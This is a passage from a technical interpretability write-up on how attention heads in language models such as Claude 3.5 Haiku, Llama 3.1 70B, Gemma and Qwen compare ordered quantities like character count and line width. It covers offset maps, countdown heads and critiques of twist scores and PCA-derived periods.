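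Mean activations are related to attention in a way that probes aren't, because the score is bilinear. If we pair every token that has count i with every newline that has width k, the average content score over those pairs is exactly the score of the two mean vectors. (In a model with rotary encodings, this leaves out the rotation that depends on token distance.) The averages can still mislead, because real text doesn't pair tokens at random. A query and a key come from the same document, and anything they share, such as a topic or a programming language, may affect the score.

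In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) trained probes on three open models to read how deeply brackets are nested. The probes were at least 99% accurate on the training data but only 53% to 57% accurate on held-out data, probably because they had learned which bracket characters tend to go with which depth. Such probes would be a particularly poor choice for an offset map, so a probe's accuracy on new text is worth checking before using its weights.

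Bassi and Tomar used averages to describe the geometry, and they acknowledge a weakness of this approach. If the tokens with a given value form two separate clusters, their average falls between the clusters, where there may be no tokens. A head could respond to both clusters but respond differently to their average. Plotting individual tokens around the curve of averages is a simple way to look for such clusters.

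For the character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the choice of vectors probably makes little difference to the sign of an offset. Gurnee and colleagues found similar patterns of similarity, including the ringing, in the mean activations, the probes and the sparse feature directions. Still, running the procedure with both kinds of vector takes little extra work. If they give offsets of opposite sign, neither should be trusted until the head's attention on real text shows which is right.

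### Cosines, raw scores and the choice of centre

A cosine doesn't depend on the lengths of the two vectors. Every score in a row uses the same query, so the query's length doesn't matter within that row. But the keys differ in length, and a longer key gets a higher raw score at the same angle.

Suppose the keys in the constructed example were 1% longer for each additional character of width, making them about 4.4 times longer over the whole range. The cosines would still give offsets of +6, 0 and −6, but the raw scores would peak at +8, +2 and −4. On a single circle, where the peak is much broader, the difference in key length would move the raw-score peak by about 10 characters instead of 2.

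The cosine map describes how the head lines up the directions of the two curves, while the raw map is closer to how the head distributes attention. When they disagree, the offset from raw scores better predicts the head's behaviour. Raw scores also don't depend on how the head's weights are divided between W_Q and W_K, whereas cosines can. Cosines are convenient for plotting because they put every row on the same scale. Subtracting each row's mean from the raw scores gives some of the same benefit without moving the row's peak.

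The peaks also have to come from the rows of the map, which give the best width for each count. Using the columns to find the best count for each width gives the same answer for an ideal rotation, but it can give a different one if some queries are longer than others.

Centring matters because raw averages usually share a large common component, which can make the cosines all close to each other and the part that depends on the quantity hard to see. Dunefsky and colleagues subtracted the mean key from the keys and the mean query from the queries before computing cosines. Subtracting one joint mean from both sets would be a mistake because it generally leaves a constant vector in each.

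Even a small constant vector left over in the queries can move the peaks. On a single circle with a period of 200, a vector one tenth as long as the count vectors can move a row's peak by up to 3.2 characters. It moves every peak towards the same width, so it increases the offset for low counts and reduces it for high ones. Averaging over tokens instead of counts can cause this error. Every line contains low counts but only wide lines contain high ones, so the token average lies too close to the start of the curve.

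However, the true mean query affects where the head attends, so after making the centred map, a researcher should add this mean back to the count vectors and recompute the raw peaks. If the peaks barely move, the interaction between the two curves determines where the head attends. If most rows now peak at the same width, the head may have a clear offset in its weights and still not behave like a shifting head.

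A map built from probes can't provide this check. Adding the same vector to all 150 probes doesn't change the classifier's predictions, so fitting the predictions doesn't determine the probes' mean. The usual penalty on large weights sets that mean to zero. The probes therefore contain no information about the mean query.

### Checking the prediction on text

The usual test is to plot the head's attention to the newline against the number of characters remaining, as Gurnee and colleagues did. A head with an offset of +6 should attend most when about six characters remain. But in evenly wrapped text, the width is fixed while the count changes. The plot therefore compares different queries, whereas the offset comes from comparing different keys for one query. The scores of all the other tokens also change along the line. A difference of a few characters between the plotted peak and the offset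 is therefore weak evidence against the map.

A more direct test uses lines of different lengths. Suppose a text contains lines of 32, 38, 44, 50 and 56 characters, and the current line has reached 44 characters. Among the newlines, the +6 head should attend most to the one that ends the 50-character line, the aligning head to the one that ends the 44-character line, and the −6 head to the one that ends the 38-character line. Changing the order of the lines separates these patterns from a tendency to attend to recent tokens. The test assumes that each newline mainly represents the length of its own line.

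Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) show in *HeadVis* why a test on a single task may not be enough. They examined one of the heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to compute line width, which attends from each newline to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the parts of long words and of years. For example, the tokenizer splits "1776" into "1" and "776", and the head attends from "776" to "1". When they tried different years in the same prompt, the head attended strongly only for 1000 to 1986. They had not found this limit by looking at the head's attention patterns or the contributions of individual features. Testing every value of a quantity can therefore reveal a restriction that a few examples would not.

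Luger and colleagues also applied a similar method to countries and cities, which have no natural order and so no offset. After they subtracted the mean from the queries for countries and from the keys for cities, the average cosine was −0.47 between a country and its own cities and 0.01 between a country and foreign cities. In the residual stream, a country and its own cities had a similarity of 0.17, so the head's weights reverse the sign. This suggests that the head should attend to whichever city doesn't belong to the country. In 98% of 185 test sentences that listed four cities from a country and one from elsewhere, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any of the others. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. Some of the head's strongest examples had nothing to do with places, and others linked places in the same region with no odd one out.

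## Countdown heads in Llama 3.1 70B

To write a sentence of exactly ten words, a model has to compare how far it has got with how far it should go, as it does when wrapping a line. Dunefsky and colleagues studied this task in Llama 3.1 70B Instruct and found three attention heads, which they call countdown heads, whose combined output grows as the end of the sentence approaches. Two of the three researchers also worked on the Claude 3.5 Haiku study, so the finding is not fully independent. But they found the heads by swapping activations between prompts, not by following sparse features, and the model's weights are public.

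### Where the model last uses the length

A typical prompt asks for a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". When asked for fewer than 11 words, the model nearly always writes a sentence of exactly the right length. At 24 words, its median error is still under four words.

The prompt gives the requested length as a number followed by the token "-word". To find out where the model uses this length, Dunefsky and colleagues paired prompts that asked for the same final word but different lengths. Suppose the final word is "telescope", the lengths are 8 and 12, and the model's two sentences begin with the same seven words. The researchers cut the 12-word sentence off after those seven words. They then copied the residual vector at "-word" from the 8-word prompt into the 12-word prompt, one layer at a time, and recorded the model's score for "telescope" as the next word. A high score means the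 model now behaves as if the sentence should have eight words.

Copying the vector has a strong effect from about layer 4, by which point the model has moved the length from the number to the "-word" token. After layer 18 the effect almost disappears. Attention heads must therefore have carried the length to later tokens by then, since no other part of the model can move information between tokens. Dunefsky and colleagues scaled each prompt's scores separately, from the lowest value at any layer to the highest, so the curve shows at which layers the effect is strongest but not its absolute size.

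### Three heads with overlapping ranges

Layer 18 has 64 heads. For each one, Dunefsky and colleagues measured how much it writes to later tokens from the "-word" token alone. If a is the attention that a later token gives to "-word", and x is the residual vector there, this contribution is

a · W_O W_V x

The vector W_O W_V x is the same for every later token in a prompt, so the norm of the head's contribution rises and falls with the attention a. The norm is a less direct measure of attention when comparing heads, because a head that attends strongly but writes a short vector would not stand out.

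Only L18H24, L18H28 and L18H30 have norms noticeably above zero. L18H28 is most active relatively early in the sentence and then fades. L18H24 becomes active around the middle, and L18H30 is most active right at the end. Their total rises smoothly and peaks just before the final word.

These ranges overlap much like those of the boundary heads in Claude 3.5 Haiku. But the plot can't show that each head peaks a constant number of words before the end of the sentence, because its horizontal axis is position divided by sentence length. A head that always peaks three words before the end would appear at 70% of a 10-word sentence and 85% of a 20-word one. A head that always peaks at 70% would peak six words before the end of the longer sentence. Plotting the norms against the number of words remaining would distinguish these two kinds of head.

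### Lengths that the prompt doesn't state

In wrapped text, the model has to infer the line width from earlier lines. Dunefsky and colleagues created a similar situation with prompts that list several random strings of equal length. Some prompts used base64 strings, which look like random letters and digits, and others used DNA sequences. Because the strings are random, the model can't tell from their content where they will end.

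The researchers suspected that the model stores each string's length at the delimiter that closes it, such as a backtick. To test this, they used prompts with two base64 strings of 30, 40 or 50 characters and the beginning of a third. They replaced the activations at the first two closing delimiters with those from a prompt whose strings had 10 to 24 characters. The model then predicted that the third string would end near the shorter length, nearly as accurately as when the prompt contained the shorter strings.

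This is good causal evidence that the closing delimiter carries the target length, as the newline carries the line width in Claude 3.5 Haiku. A general disturbance might make the model end strings early, but it wouldn't make the predicted end follow the length in the other prompt. But the test doesn't identify which heads read the delimiter, since any later head could have used the replaced activations.

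Dunefsky and colleagues also asked whether the countdown heads' keys encode a length inferred from earlier strings in the same way as one stated in words. They compared the keys at the closing delimiters of base64 and DNA strings with the keys at "-word" in prompts asking for a k-word sentence. Each length in one kind of prompt had a single best match in the other, and similarity fell for shorter and longer lengths. These matches lay close to straight lines.

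A shared key curve would explain how the same heads can serve several tasks, because they wouldn't need separate query weights for each. The residual vectors may still differ between tasks in ways that a comparison of keys misses, because the key weights reduce this model's 8,192-dimensional residual stream to 128 dimensions and discard the rest.

### Mostly aligning heads

The geometric analysis uses base64 strings of 5 to 49 characters. Dunefsky and colleagues recorded keys at the delimiter that closes the second string and each countdown head's queries at every position in the third. Once centred, the keys and queries lie on similar curves in the first three principal components, and the key for a given length aligns best with queries at the same position in the string. The cosine similarity maps also show ringing.

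| Head | When its output is large in sentences | Where its map peaks for strings | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| L18H28 | early, then fading | lengths greater than the position | shifting |
| L18H24 | from the middle onwards | near the diagonal | aligning |
| L18H30 | at the very end | near the diagonal | aligning |

Only one of the three heads clearly shifts, perhaps because of the task. When wrapping a line, the model must detect some way ahead that a long word won't fit, whereas the strings here end exactly at the target length. An aligning head also has an advantage for counting down because its attention rises all the way to the target, which avoids the ambiguous output of a head that peaks earlier.

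L18H24 and L18H30 both peak near the diagonal but become active at different times. The cosine map can't explain this, because it doesn't show how high a head's scores are compared with the scores of the other tokens. Suppose two heads have an offset of zero and their scores fall by 1 for each word remaining. At the target, one head's score is 3 above the level at which it would give the length token half of its attention, and the other's is only 1 above. The attention to the length token would then be as follows:

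| Words remaining | Higher-scoring head | Lower-scoring head |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 12% | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 12% |
| 1 | 88% | 50% |
| 0 | 95% | 73% |

Both heads have the same offset, but the first becomes active earlier, so heads can cover different ranges with the same twist. If the two heads write in different directions, their summed output also traces a curve, because one head's output rises before the other's.

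The skew in L18H28's map might have another cause. If the third string was as long as the other two, as in the patching experiment, a query at position 40 can only come from a prompt whose strings have at least 40 characters, while a query at position 5 can come from any prompt. The average target length would then be 27 for queries at position 5 and 44.5 for those at position 40. If L18H28's queries contained some information about the target as well as the position, early positions would match greater lengths without any shift. Using a third string of a different length would separate position from target. The head's early activity in the sentence task makes a real shift more likely, though Dunefsky and colleagues don't report its size.

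Unlike Gurnee and colleagues, Dunefsky and colleagues report no control with a random head. They also recorded queries and keys while the model ran, instead of multiplying probes by the head's weights. Recording is a valid approach, since averaging a head's queries before any rotary rotation gives the same vector as multiplying the average residual vector by W_Q. But all the recordings come from one type of prompt, which is a limitation. Longer strings also push the closing delimiter further into the text, so a curve that seems to represent string length could partly represent position in the prompt.

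Neither study switched off the heads that make the comparison. The patching experiments in Llama change the stored length, which is an input to the countdown heads. They show that the length matters, but not that the model needs these three heads to use it.

### One key head for all three

Attention heads in Llama 3.1 70B are easier to compare because groups of them share keys. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), each layer has 64 query heads but only 8 key-value heads, an arrangement called "grouped-query attention" in *GQA* (2023). Heads 24 to 31 form one group, so all three countdown heads use the same keys. If the offsets of L18H28 and L18H24 differ, their query weights must place the query curve differently relative to the shared key curve.

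If each head had its own keys, this statement would mean little, because the twist could equally be assigned to the keys. But these eight heads share a key head, so any rewriting of the keys requires a matching change that is the same for all eight heads' queries. Rewriting the keys therefore can't turn a difference between two query curves into a difference between keys.

The grouping is unlikely to be a coincidence. Three heads picked at random from the 64 would all share a key head about once in 93 times. The heads probably share one because, once training has produced keys that carry a length, all eight heads in the group can use them.

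Shared keys also allow a clean version of the test missing from both studies. Copying L18H24's query weights into L18H28 would give the two heads identical attention patterns without changing either head's value or output weights. If the model uses L18H28's early activity to plan the end of a sentence, the edit should disturb the model's sentence lengths. The edit might also change L18H28's behavior on unrelated text, so the researcher would have to compare its effects on counting tasks and on other text.

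### Before or after the rotary rotation

Llama rotates its queries and keys with RoPE. If the query is at position i and the key at position j, the score is

score = qᵀ Rʲ⁻ⁱ k / √128

where q and k are the vectors before rotation and R rotates 64 pairs of coordinates at different speeds. Dunefsky and colleagues don't say whether they recorded the queries and keys before or after this step, and the interpretation of their curves depends on it.

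If the vectors were recorded before the rotation, the query curve is good evidence that the model's residual stream stores the position in the string, as Claude 3.5 Haiku's does the character count. If they were recorded afterwards, the rotation alone could have produced the curve, because it would move even a constant query around each of 64 circles as the token position increased.

The distinction matters because a head could count down using the rotation alone. The third string starts soon after the delimiter that closes the second, so the distance back to that delimiter measures how far the model is into the third string. Barbero and colleagues prove that for any query and any distance, there is a key that makes the score highest at that distance. The delimiter could therefore have a key that peaks 20 tokens later after a 20-token string and 30 tokens later after a 30-token string. The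 head would compare a stored length with a distance in the text, and the model wouldn't need to store a position curve.

Rotation by token position can't fully explain the key curve. In a prompt asking for a k-word sentence, the "-word" token has the same position for every k, so its rotation doesn't change. But the keys at that token vary with k and match the keys for strings of different lengths. There is no comparable result for the queries, whose token position always increases as the string goes on.

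The rotation speeds suggest that the effect may be small. Llama 3 uses a base of 500,000, so more than half of the 64 pairs turn by less than six degrees over 50 tokens. Barbero and colleagues found that Gemma 7B relies mostly on the slowest pairs, and they report consistent results for Llama 3.1 8B. If the countdown heads also rely on the slowest pairs, recording before or after the rotation would make little difference, and the rotation would be too slow to indicate position in a short string. But Barbero and colleagues averaged over many heads, and they also found heads that attend by position and rely on the fastest pairs. Measuring how much of each countdown head's queries and keys lies in the fast pairs would show whether it relies on the fast pairs or the slow ones.

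Centring removes another effect of the rotation. *Relative Positions Generalize, Absolute Positions Memorize* (2026) shows that the average query and the average key can by themselves produce a preference for a certain token distance. Their contribution to the score is a sum of cosines,

g(s) = Σ pᵢ cos(sθᵢ)

where s measures the distance from the preferred one, θᵢ is the speed of pair i, and pᵢ is its strength. This preference doesn't depend on the target length. In a countdown head, it would pull attention towards a fixed position in every string, and a map of centred queries and keys would not show it.

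Varying the amount of filler between the second and third strings could distinguish the two accounts, because it changes the token distance without changing the position in the third string. If the rotation supplies the position, more filler should make attention to the delimiter peak earlier in the third string, whereas if the residual stream supplies it, the peak should not move.

### Searching ordinary text for further uses

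Dunefsky and colleagues then looked for other tasks that use the countdown heads. From the sentence task, they took the average output of layer 18's attention at a given number of words from the end and subtracted the average at all other positions. This gave a probe direction for, say, "two words left". They applied these probes to 10,000 samples from the Pile, a large collection of text, and to 5,000 chatbot conversations. Another language model, Claude Opus 4.6, summarised the passages with the strongest responses, and the researchers chose the ones they found interesting:

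| Text | What sets the length |
|---|---|
| Tweets quoted in news articles | the 280-character limit |
| SHA-256 hashes | the prefix "sha256", which implies 64 characters |
| DNA sequences | earlier sequences of the same length |
| Cells in text tables | the cells in the row above |
| Lists of coin tosses | a number stated earlier in the reply |
| Rounded numbers | the number of digits requested |
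| Haiku | the 5-7-5 syllable pattern |

The DNA example came first and gave the researchers the idea for the repeated-string experiments. The later patching and key comparisons therefore confirm that in at least one of these discoveries, the model stores a length and uses it.

The other examples are weaker evidence. The probes read the combined output of all 64 heads in the layer, so a strong response might not come from the three countdown heads. The researchers also selected the examples by hand and don't report how many strong responses had nothing to do with counting. Tweets are the least convincing example because many end well before the limit, and a model may recognise their endings in other ways. Measuring how much the three heads contribute in each passage, and which token they attend to, would show which examples involve the same comparison.

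Work on a smaller Llama model suggests that information about remaining length is widespread but not uniform. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes to predict how many tokens remained in a model's answer. On school maths problems, the probe for Llama 3.1 8B was off by an average of 36.6 tokens, compared with 70.2 for the best constant guess. Pushing the activations at layer 24 along the probe's direction made the answers longer or shorter.

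But Merzouk and colleagues' probes didn't transfer equally well in both directions. Across three models, probes trained on counting exercises didn't beat a constant guess on natural-language tasks in any of 22 combinations. Probes trained on natural-language tasks succeeded on counting exercises in 10 of 18. A probe trained on counting down may have learned to read the number the model has just written, which is useless on other tasks. The probes also read every layer at once, so these results don't contradict a shared set of countdown heads. But they make it risky to infer from a probe's response on a new task that the model is counting in the same way.

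## Scoring every head in Gemma and Qwen for twisting

Researchers found the boundary heads and the countdown heads by tracing a task back through a model. Bassi and Tomar instead scored every attention head in three open models for how strongly it twists a feature curve: Gemma-2-2B (208 heads), Gemma-2-9B (672) and Qwen3-4B (1,152). The score needs only a head's W_Q and a few average vectors, but it can't distinguish a shifting head from an aligning one.

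### The scores

Bassi and Tomar chose four tasks in which tokens carry an ordered label:

| Task | Label | Text |
|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0 to 10 | half synthetic, half real code |
| Indentation | 0 to 5 levels of four spaces | Python code |
| Table position | row 0 to 14, column 0 to 8 | synthetic Markdown tables |
| Numeric magnitude | 0 to 8, the power of ten | web text |

For each value v of a label, they averaged the residual vectors of all tokens with that value to get h_v. Multiplying h_v by a head's query weights gives an average query, q_v = W_Q h_v. They then computed three scores for each head.

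The **twist score** compares distances before and after the multiplication. Let d_resid be the list of distances |h_u − h_v| for every pair of values, and d_Q the list of distances |q_u − q_v| for the same pairs. Then

twist = 1 − corr(d_resid, d_Q)

where corr is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation. The score is 0 if the two lists are proportional and can rise to 2 if the largest distances become the smallest.

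The **alignment score** is the share of the average queries' variance that lies along their first principal component:

alignment = variance along the first component / total variance

It is 1 if the queries lie on a straight line. Despite its name, it is unrelated to whether a head is an aligning head, which depends on the head's offset.

The **ordinality score** measures whether the queries are in the right order along that component:

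ordinality = |ρ(v, p_v)|

Here p_v is the coordinate of q_v on the first component, and ρ is the Spearman correlation, which uses only the ranks. The score is 1 if the values appear in perfect order, forwards or backwards.

### Strong twisting in Qwen

The highest twist score of any head was as follows:

| Task | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 0.033 | 0.060 | 0.131 |
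| Indentation | 0.214 | 0.331 | 0.803 |
| Table rows | 0.215 | 0.135 | 0.237 |
| Numeric magnitude | 0.210 | 0.288 | 0.724 |

In Bassi and Tomar's own numbers, Qwen's value for indentation twisting (0.803) is 3.8 times one Gemma value and 2.4 times the other, not the 4 to 10 times they describe. For numeric magnitude, the ratios are 3.4 and 2.5, and for table rows the models hardly differ.

Qwen3-4B has more than five times as many heads as Gemma-2-2B, which would tend to raise its highest score but probably isn't the main reason for the difference. In all three models the highest score is about five to eight times the mean, so the mean twist for indentation is also higher in Qwen3-4B, at roughly 0.10 to 0.16 compared with 0.03 to 0.04 in Gemma-2-2B. Bassi and Tomar suggest that Qwen's rotary encoding might be responsible, but this seems unlikely because Gemma 2 uses rotary encoding too,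 and the score uses queries from before the rotation.

Another possibility is that one direction dominates Qwen's residual stream. In its middle layers, the share of variance in the indentation averages explained by their first principal component jumps to nearly 100%, compared with 45% to 65% in the Gemma models. If a head's W_Q removes that direction, the distances between its queries depend on the small remainder, and the twist score can be high without the head doing anything special. The formula also omits the normalisation before W_Q, which may shrink a dominant direction. But Qwen's averages for table rows also collapse onto one direction, and the highest twist score for that task is only 0.237. A dominant direction would therefore explain the indentation scores only if heads treat it differently in the two tasks.

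Bassi and Tomar use ordinality to separate two kinds of twisting. The Qwen heads that twist indentation most strongly have ordinality scores of at least 0.77, which Bassi and Tomar interpret as a sign of the structured rearrangement that Gurnee and colleagues found for character counts. The Qwen heads that twist numeric magnitude most strongly have scores of at most 0.23.

The difference is large, but 0.77 is a weak standard for six levels of indentation. The order 0, 1, 4, 3, 2, 5 reaches it even though levels 2 and 4 are swapped. Of the 720 possible orders, 74 score this high, so a random order passes about 10% of the time. Several heads passing is better evidence than one, but heads in the same layer take the same averages as input, so they aren't independent. The numeric heads look no better than chance, because about half of random orders of nine values score 0.23 or less.

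The low twist for bracket depth is also hard to interpret. Bassi and Tomar think the token embeddings already put brackets in the right place on the curve, so heads only need to read it. However, in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B, depth 0 has its own direction while the averages for depths 2 to 10 are nearly identical. An outlier like this keeps the twist score low whatever happens to the other values. If depth 0 were three times as far from every other depth as depths 1 and 10 are from each other, a head that completely shuffled depths 1 to 10 but left depth 0 in place would have a twist of only about 0.05.

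### Why the twist score misses the offset

The problem appears in a small example where the values 1, 2, 3 and 4 lie a quarter turn apart on a circle, at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). The attending token can carry 1, 2 or 3, and each key can carry any of the four.

| Head | Query for 1 | Query for 2 | Query for 3 | Best keys | Twist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligning | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 0 |
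| Shifting by +1 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) | (0, −1) | 2, 3, 4 | 0 |
| Aligning, rewritten | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (−1, 0) | 1, 2, 3 | 2 |

The shifting head rotates the queries by a quarter turn. Rotations don't change distances, so the head's twist score is 0, the same as the aligning head's. The score can't detect the offset, because the offset depends on where the queries lie relative to the keys, and the formula doesn't include the keys.

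The rewritten head multiplies the second coordinate of every query by 3 and divides the second coordinate of every key by 3, so all its attention scores are the same as the original aligning head's. But the distances between neighbouring queries grow from 1.41 to 3.16, while the distance between the queries for 1 and 3 stays at 2. The longest distance has become the shortest, so the twist score rises from 0 to 2. With three points and two equal distances, the correlation can only be 1 or −1, which makes the jump as large as possible. With more values, the jump would usually be smaller.

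Every head has this freedom to change W_Q and W_K together. Rotary encoding restricts it. The change in the example is still allowed if the two coordinates belong to different rotating pairs, because scaling a whole pair doesn't interfere with rotating it. Qwen3 also normalises each query and key and then applies learned gains, which can absorb the same rescaling. The twist score ignores those gains.

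So the score measures how much W_Q changes which values are close together. A head can cause this by stretching some directions that carry the quantity and shrinking others, or by barely reading the quantity, which leaves mostly noise in the distances between its average queries. Ordinality can help rule out the second case, but it is unreliable when many values lie evenly around a full circle. The circle varies equally in every direction, so its first principal component is arbitrary. Depending on the direction, ordinality is anywhere between 0 and 0.75, and a head that rotates the circle perfectly could look incoherent.

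The alignment score doesn't help either, because two constructions that can both produce a constant offset have different scores. Queries on an evenly filled circle have an alignment of 0.5. In the parabola construction, where only the key curve bends, the queries lie on a straight line and have an alignment of 1.

Bassi and Tomar also take the rise in alignment through the layers as a sign that attention heads build the curves. For Qwen's indentation averages, the share of variance on the first component rises from a minimum of 0.46 to a maximum of 0.98. W_Q can't build the curves, because queries never enter the residual stream. OV circuits or feed-forward blocks could, but the three scores don't measure those.

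A better search would need little extra data. Indentation is a good candidate because the same label applies at both tokens. In Python, the line that opens a block is indented one level less than the lines inside it, so a head that attends from a line back to the one that opened its block would have an offset of −1. Multiplying the existing averages by W_K as well as W_Q gives an offset map for each head, and the usual checks on real text would follow. For tables, the query quantity could be the column at the current token, and the key quantity could be the number of columns in the header row.

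### Curves without heads

Bassi and Tomar also studied the curves themselves. In the middle and late layers, one component accounts for more than 90% of the variance of the averages for bracket depth and for table columns. Indentation needs two or three components, and numeric magnitude needs four or five with no clear order. In the Gemma models, some sparse features for bracket depth become steadily more or less active as depth increases, but none of the top 20 for numeric magnitude changes steadily with magnitude in any layer they examined.

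To test whether a few directions carry each label, Bassi and Tomar replaced a token's activation along the top three components with that of a token with a different value. This lowered the accuracy of probes for brackets, indentation and tables by 0.26 to 0.83, while doing the same along three random directions lowered it by at most 0.01. They report that the top components have over 28 times the effect of random directions in every case, but their figures for numeric magnitude in Qwen3-4B are 22.2 and 3.10, a ratio of about 7. They acknowledge that the test doesn't measure the model's behaviour. It also isn't surprising that a linear probe depends on these components, since they are defined as the directions in which the averages differ.

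Sinii and Balagansky of T-Tech, who studied the original character-counting task in open models, also did not examine any heads. They found that a linear probe predicts the count with an R² of 0.87 in Gemma-2-9B and 0.85 in Qwen3 8B, but only 0.36 in GPT-2. The sparse features that vary most with the count have peaks spread over almost the whole line, including one near 62 characters in Llama 3.1 8B and one near 69 in Gemma-2-9B. Gemma-2-9B appears in both studies, has a clear count curve and predicts newlines well, so it would be a good place to look for boundary heads with an offset map.

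### Is the period of 155 characters real?

Sinii and Balagansky fitted a period of about 155 characters to the angle of the count curve, and they note that this is close to 150, the width at which they wrapped all their text. Todd and colleagues used the same method on Llama 3.1 8B and got 154.77. But they also measured the curve on text wrapped at 150 characters, so the agreement doesn't establish that the period is a property of the model.

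Principal component analysis can produce waves from data that contains none. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a study by Shinn that calls these waves phantom oscillations. Smooth signals of limited length tend to produce them. *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training* (2018) derives them for a random walk of n steps in many dimensions. The walk's coordinate on component k follows

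cos(πkt/n)

so the first component goes through half a cycle and the second through a full one. The random walk has no period of its own. The length of each wave comes only from n.

*From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024), which studies networks trained on nuclear physics data, describes how to recognise phantom oscillations. Each component has its own frequency, and components with lower frequencies explain more variance. A real circle needs two components with the same frequency, a quarter of a cycle apart.

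The first two components of the random walk form a parabola when plotted against each other. The parabola bends around the origin, so the angle keeps advancing along it, as it would on a circle, and fitting a line to the angles gives an apparent period. This period is 1.23 times the range of values if the first component is twice as large as the second, as in a random walk, and 1.13 times if the two are equally large. The line fits well in both cases (R² of about 0.98 and 0.99), so the R² of 0.98 that Sinii and Balagansky report for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B is not evidence of a circle.

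The results also include a more informative number, the average turn per character, which depends only on the angles at the two ends of the curve. The slope of the fitted line depends more on how the angle changes in between. The two values would be equal for a point moving steadily around a circle.

| Curve | Average turn | Turn from fitted period | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.94° | 2.33° | 20% |
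| Qwen3 8B | 1.90° | 2.33° | 23% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 1.76° | 2.32° | 32% |
| Parabola, equal components | – | – | 18% |
| Parabola, first twice as large | – | – | 26% |

In all three models, the curve turns more slowly near the ends than in the middle, by about as much as the parabolas do. Part of the difference could arise because the curve doesn't quite complete a circle, so its average is slightly off the circle's centre. But for an arc with this period, that effect would be only about 5%.

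Whether the phantom account also gives the right period depends on the range of counts. For 150 counts, the parabolas predict a period of 170 to 184 characters, which is too long, but Sinii and Balagansky probably used fewer. They report that the angle moved in its usual direction in 99.2%, 97.7%, 80.0% and 57.7% of steps in four models, and all four percentages fit a total of 130 steps. That implies 131 counts, for which the parabolas predict a period of 148 to 161 characters.

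The results of Todd and colleagues fit a random walk less well. In their averages over counts from 1 to 150, the first two components rotate and the third rises almost steadily, whereas in a random walk the first component is the steady one. The curve in Llama 3.1 8B is therefore probably not a pure phantom, but its period of 155 has only been measured on text wrapped at 150 characters and may not hold over another range.

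Wrapping text at 300 characters would be a good test. If the period is real, the curve should go round almost twice, with counts of 20 and 175 at nearly the same angle. If the period comes from the range, the curve should still make less than one turn, and the fitted period should rise to about 340 to 370. A model that scales its count curve to the line width would also give the second result, so the text should include shorter lines.

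The answer matters for attention heads because a rotation can move points along a circle but not along a parabola. It doesn't affect the evidence that a count curve exists or that the model uses it. The offset maps for Claude 3.5 Haiku are also unaffected, because they compare probe vectors directly and don't depend on principal components.

### A model trained at one width

In *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers*, Chaudhari trained a small transformer from scratch to predict line breaks in synthetic text with a single fixed line width. Its predictions abruptly became accurate at the same time as a one-dimensional curve for the character count appeared. Removing the count subspace had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve approached its final shape.

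During the change, updates to the attention weights were also low-rank, meaning that they changed only a few directions, and the loss surface briefly had a direction of negative curvature. Chaudhari interprets this as the model escaping from a saddle point, a place where the loss is nearly flat but can still fall in some direction. Smaller initial weights delayed the transition.

This is useful evidence that the curve forms because it helps with the task, but it provides little evidence about shifting. If every line has the same width, the model can learn that width as a constant instead of looking it up at an earlier newline. Without a second quantity that varies, there is no key curve. The low-rank changes to the attention weights could come entirely from heads that learn to count.

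Training the same model on documents of different widths would require it to compare count with width. Computing offset maps at regular checkpoints would then show whether heads learn to align the count and width curves before learning to shift them, or learn both at once.

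## Finding which features a head pairs when the quantity is not known in advance

To make an offset map, a researcher has to name a quantity and label it at both tokens. Gurnee and colleagues didn't have such a quantity when they began studying line breaking. Their first attempts, using probes and patching (copying activations between prompts), went badly. They didn't know to separate the character count from the line width, so they used some probes to look for a mixture of the two, which the model doesn't represent cleanly. They also didn't expect the width to appear only at newlines, and they started with one-dimensional regressions, which can't reveal a curve. They made progress only after they broke the head's scores down into sparse features.

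### Multiplying out the score

Kamath and colleagues call this breakdown query-key attribution. A sparse autoencoder approximates a residual vector as a sum of feature directions f, each multiplied by how active the feature is, plus a fixed bias vector b. Adding the remaining error e makes the sum exact:

x_q = Σ aᵢfᵢ + b + e_q
x_k = Σ cⱼfⱼ + b + e_k

Multiplied out, the score has one term for each pair of parts. For query feature i and key feature j, the term is

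aᵢ cⱼ fᵢᵀ W_QK fⱼ / √d_head

If 50 features are active at each token, there are 52 × 52 = 2,704 terms, including those for the biases and errors. The researcher sorts the terms by size and reads the descriptions of the features in the largest ones.

| Query part | Key part | Effect of the term |
|---|---|---|
| feature | feature | favours or penalises a particular pairing |
| bias | feature | favours or penalises that key feature whatever the attending token is |
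| feature or bias | bias | adds about the same amount to every key, so the softmax mostly cancels it |
| error | anything | unexplained |
| anything | error | unexplained |

The bias terms can matter. In heads that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses for multiple-choice questions, Kamath and colleagues found a large term between the query bias and features for a correct answer. These heads always tend to attend to correct answers, and do so more strongly when there is a question to answer.

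If the model normalises the residual vector before attention, the researcher has to treat that step as a fixed linear map for the prompt and apply it to each feature direction before using the formula. In a model with rotary encodings, W_QK also has to include the rotation for the distance between the two tokens.

### From one pair to a curve

The first attribution graph for line breaking contained several edges from features at the previous newline to features that predict a newline. To find out which heads carry such an edge, Kamath and colleagues calculate each head's contribution to it:

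a_s a_t (v_tᵀ W_O W_V v_s) × attention

Here v_s and v_t are the directions of the source and target features, and a_s and a_t are their activations. Query-key attribution then explains the attention itself. For the boundary head, the top pair was a feature for a previous line of 40 to 60 characters and a feature for a count of 35 to 50.

This pair suggests which quantities the head compares, but it doesn't establish an offset. Each term includes the activations, so only features active on the prompt can appear. On the "aluminum" prompt, with a count of 42 and a width of 50, an aligning head could have the same top pair because no other count and width features are strongly active there.

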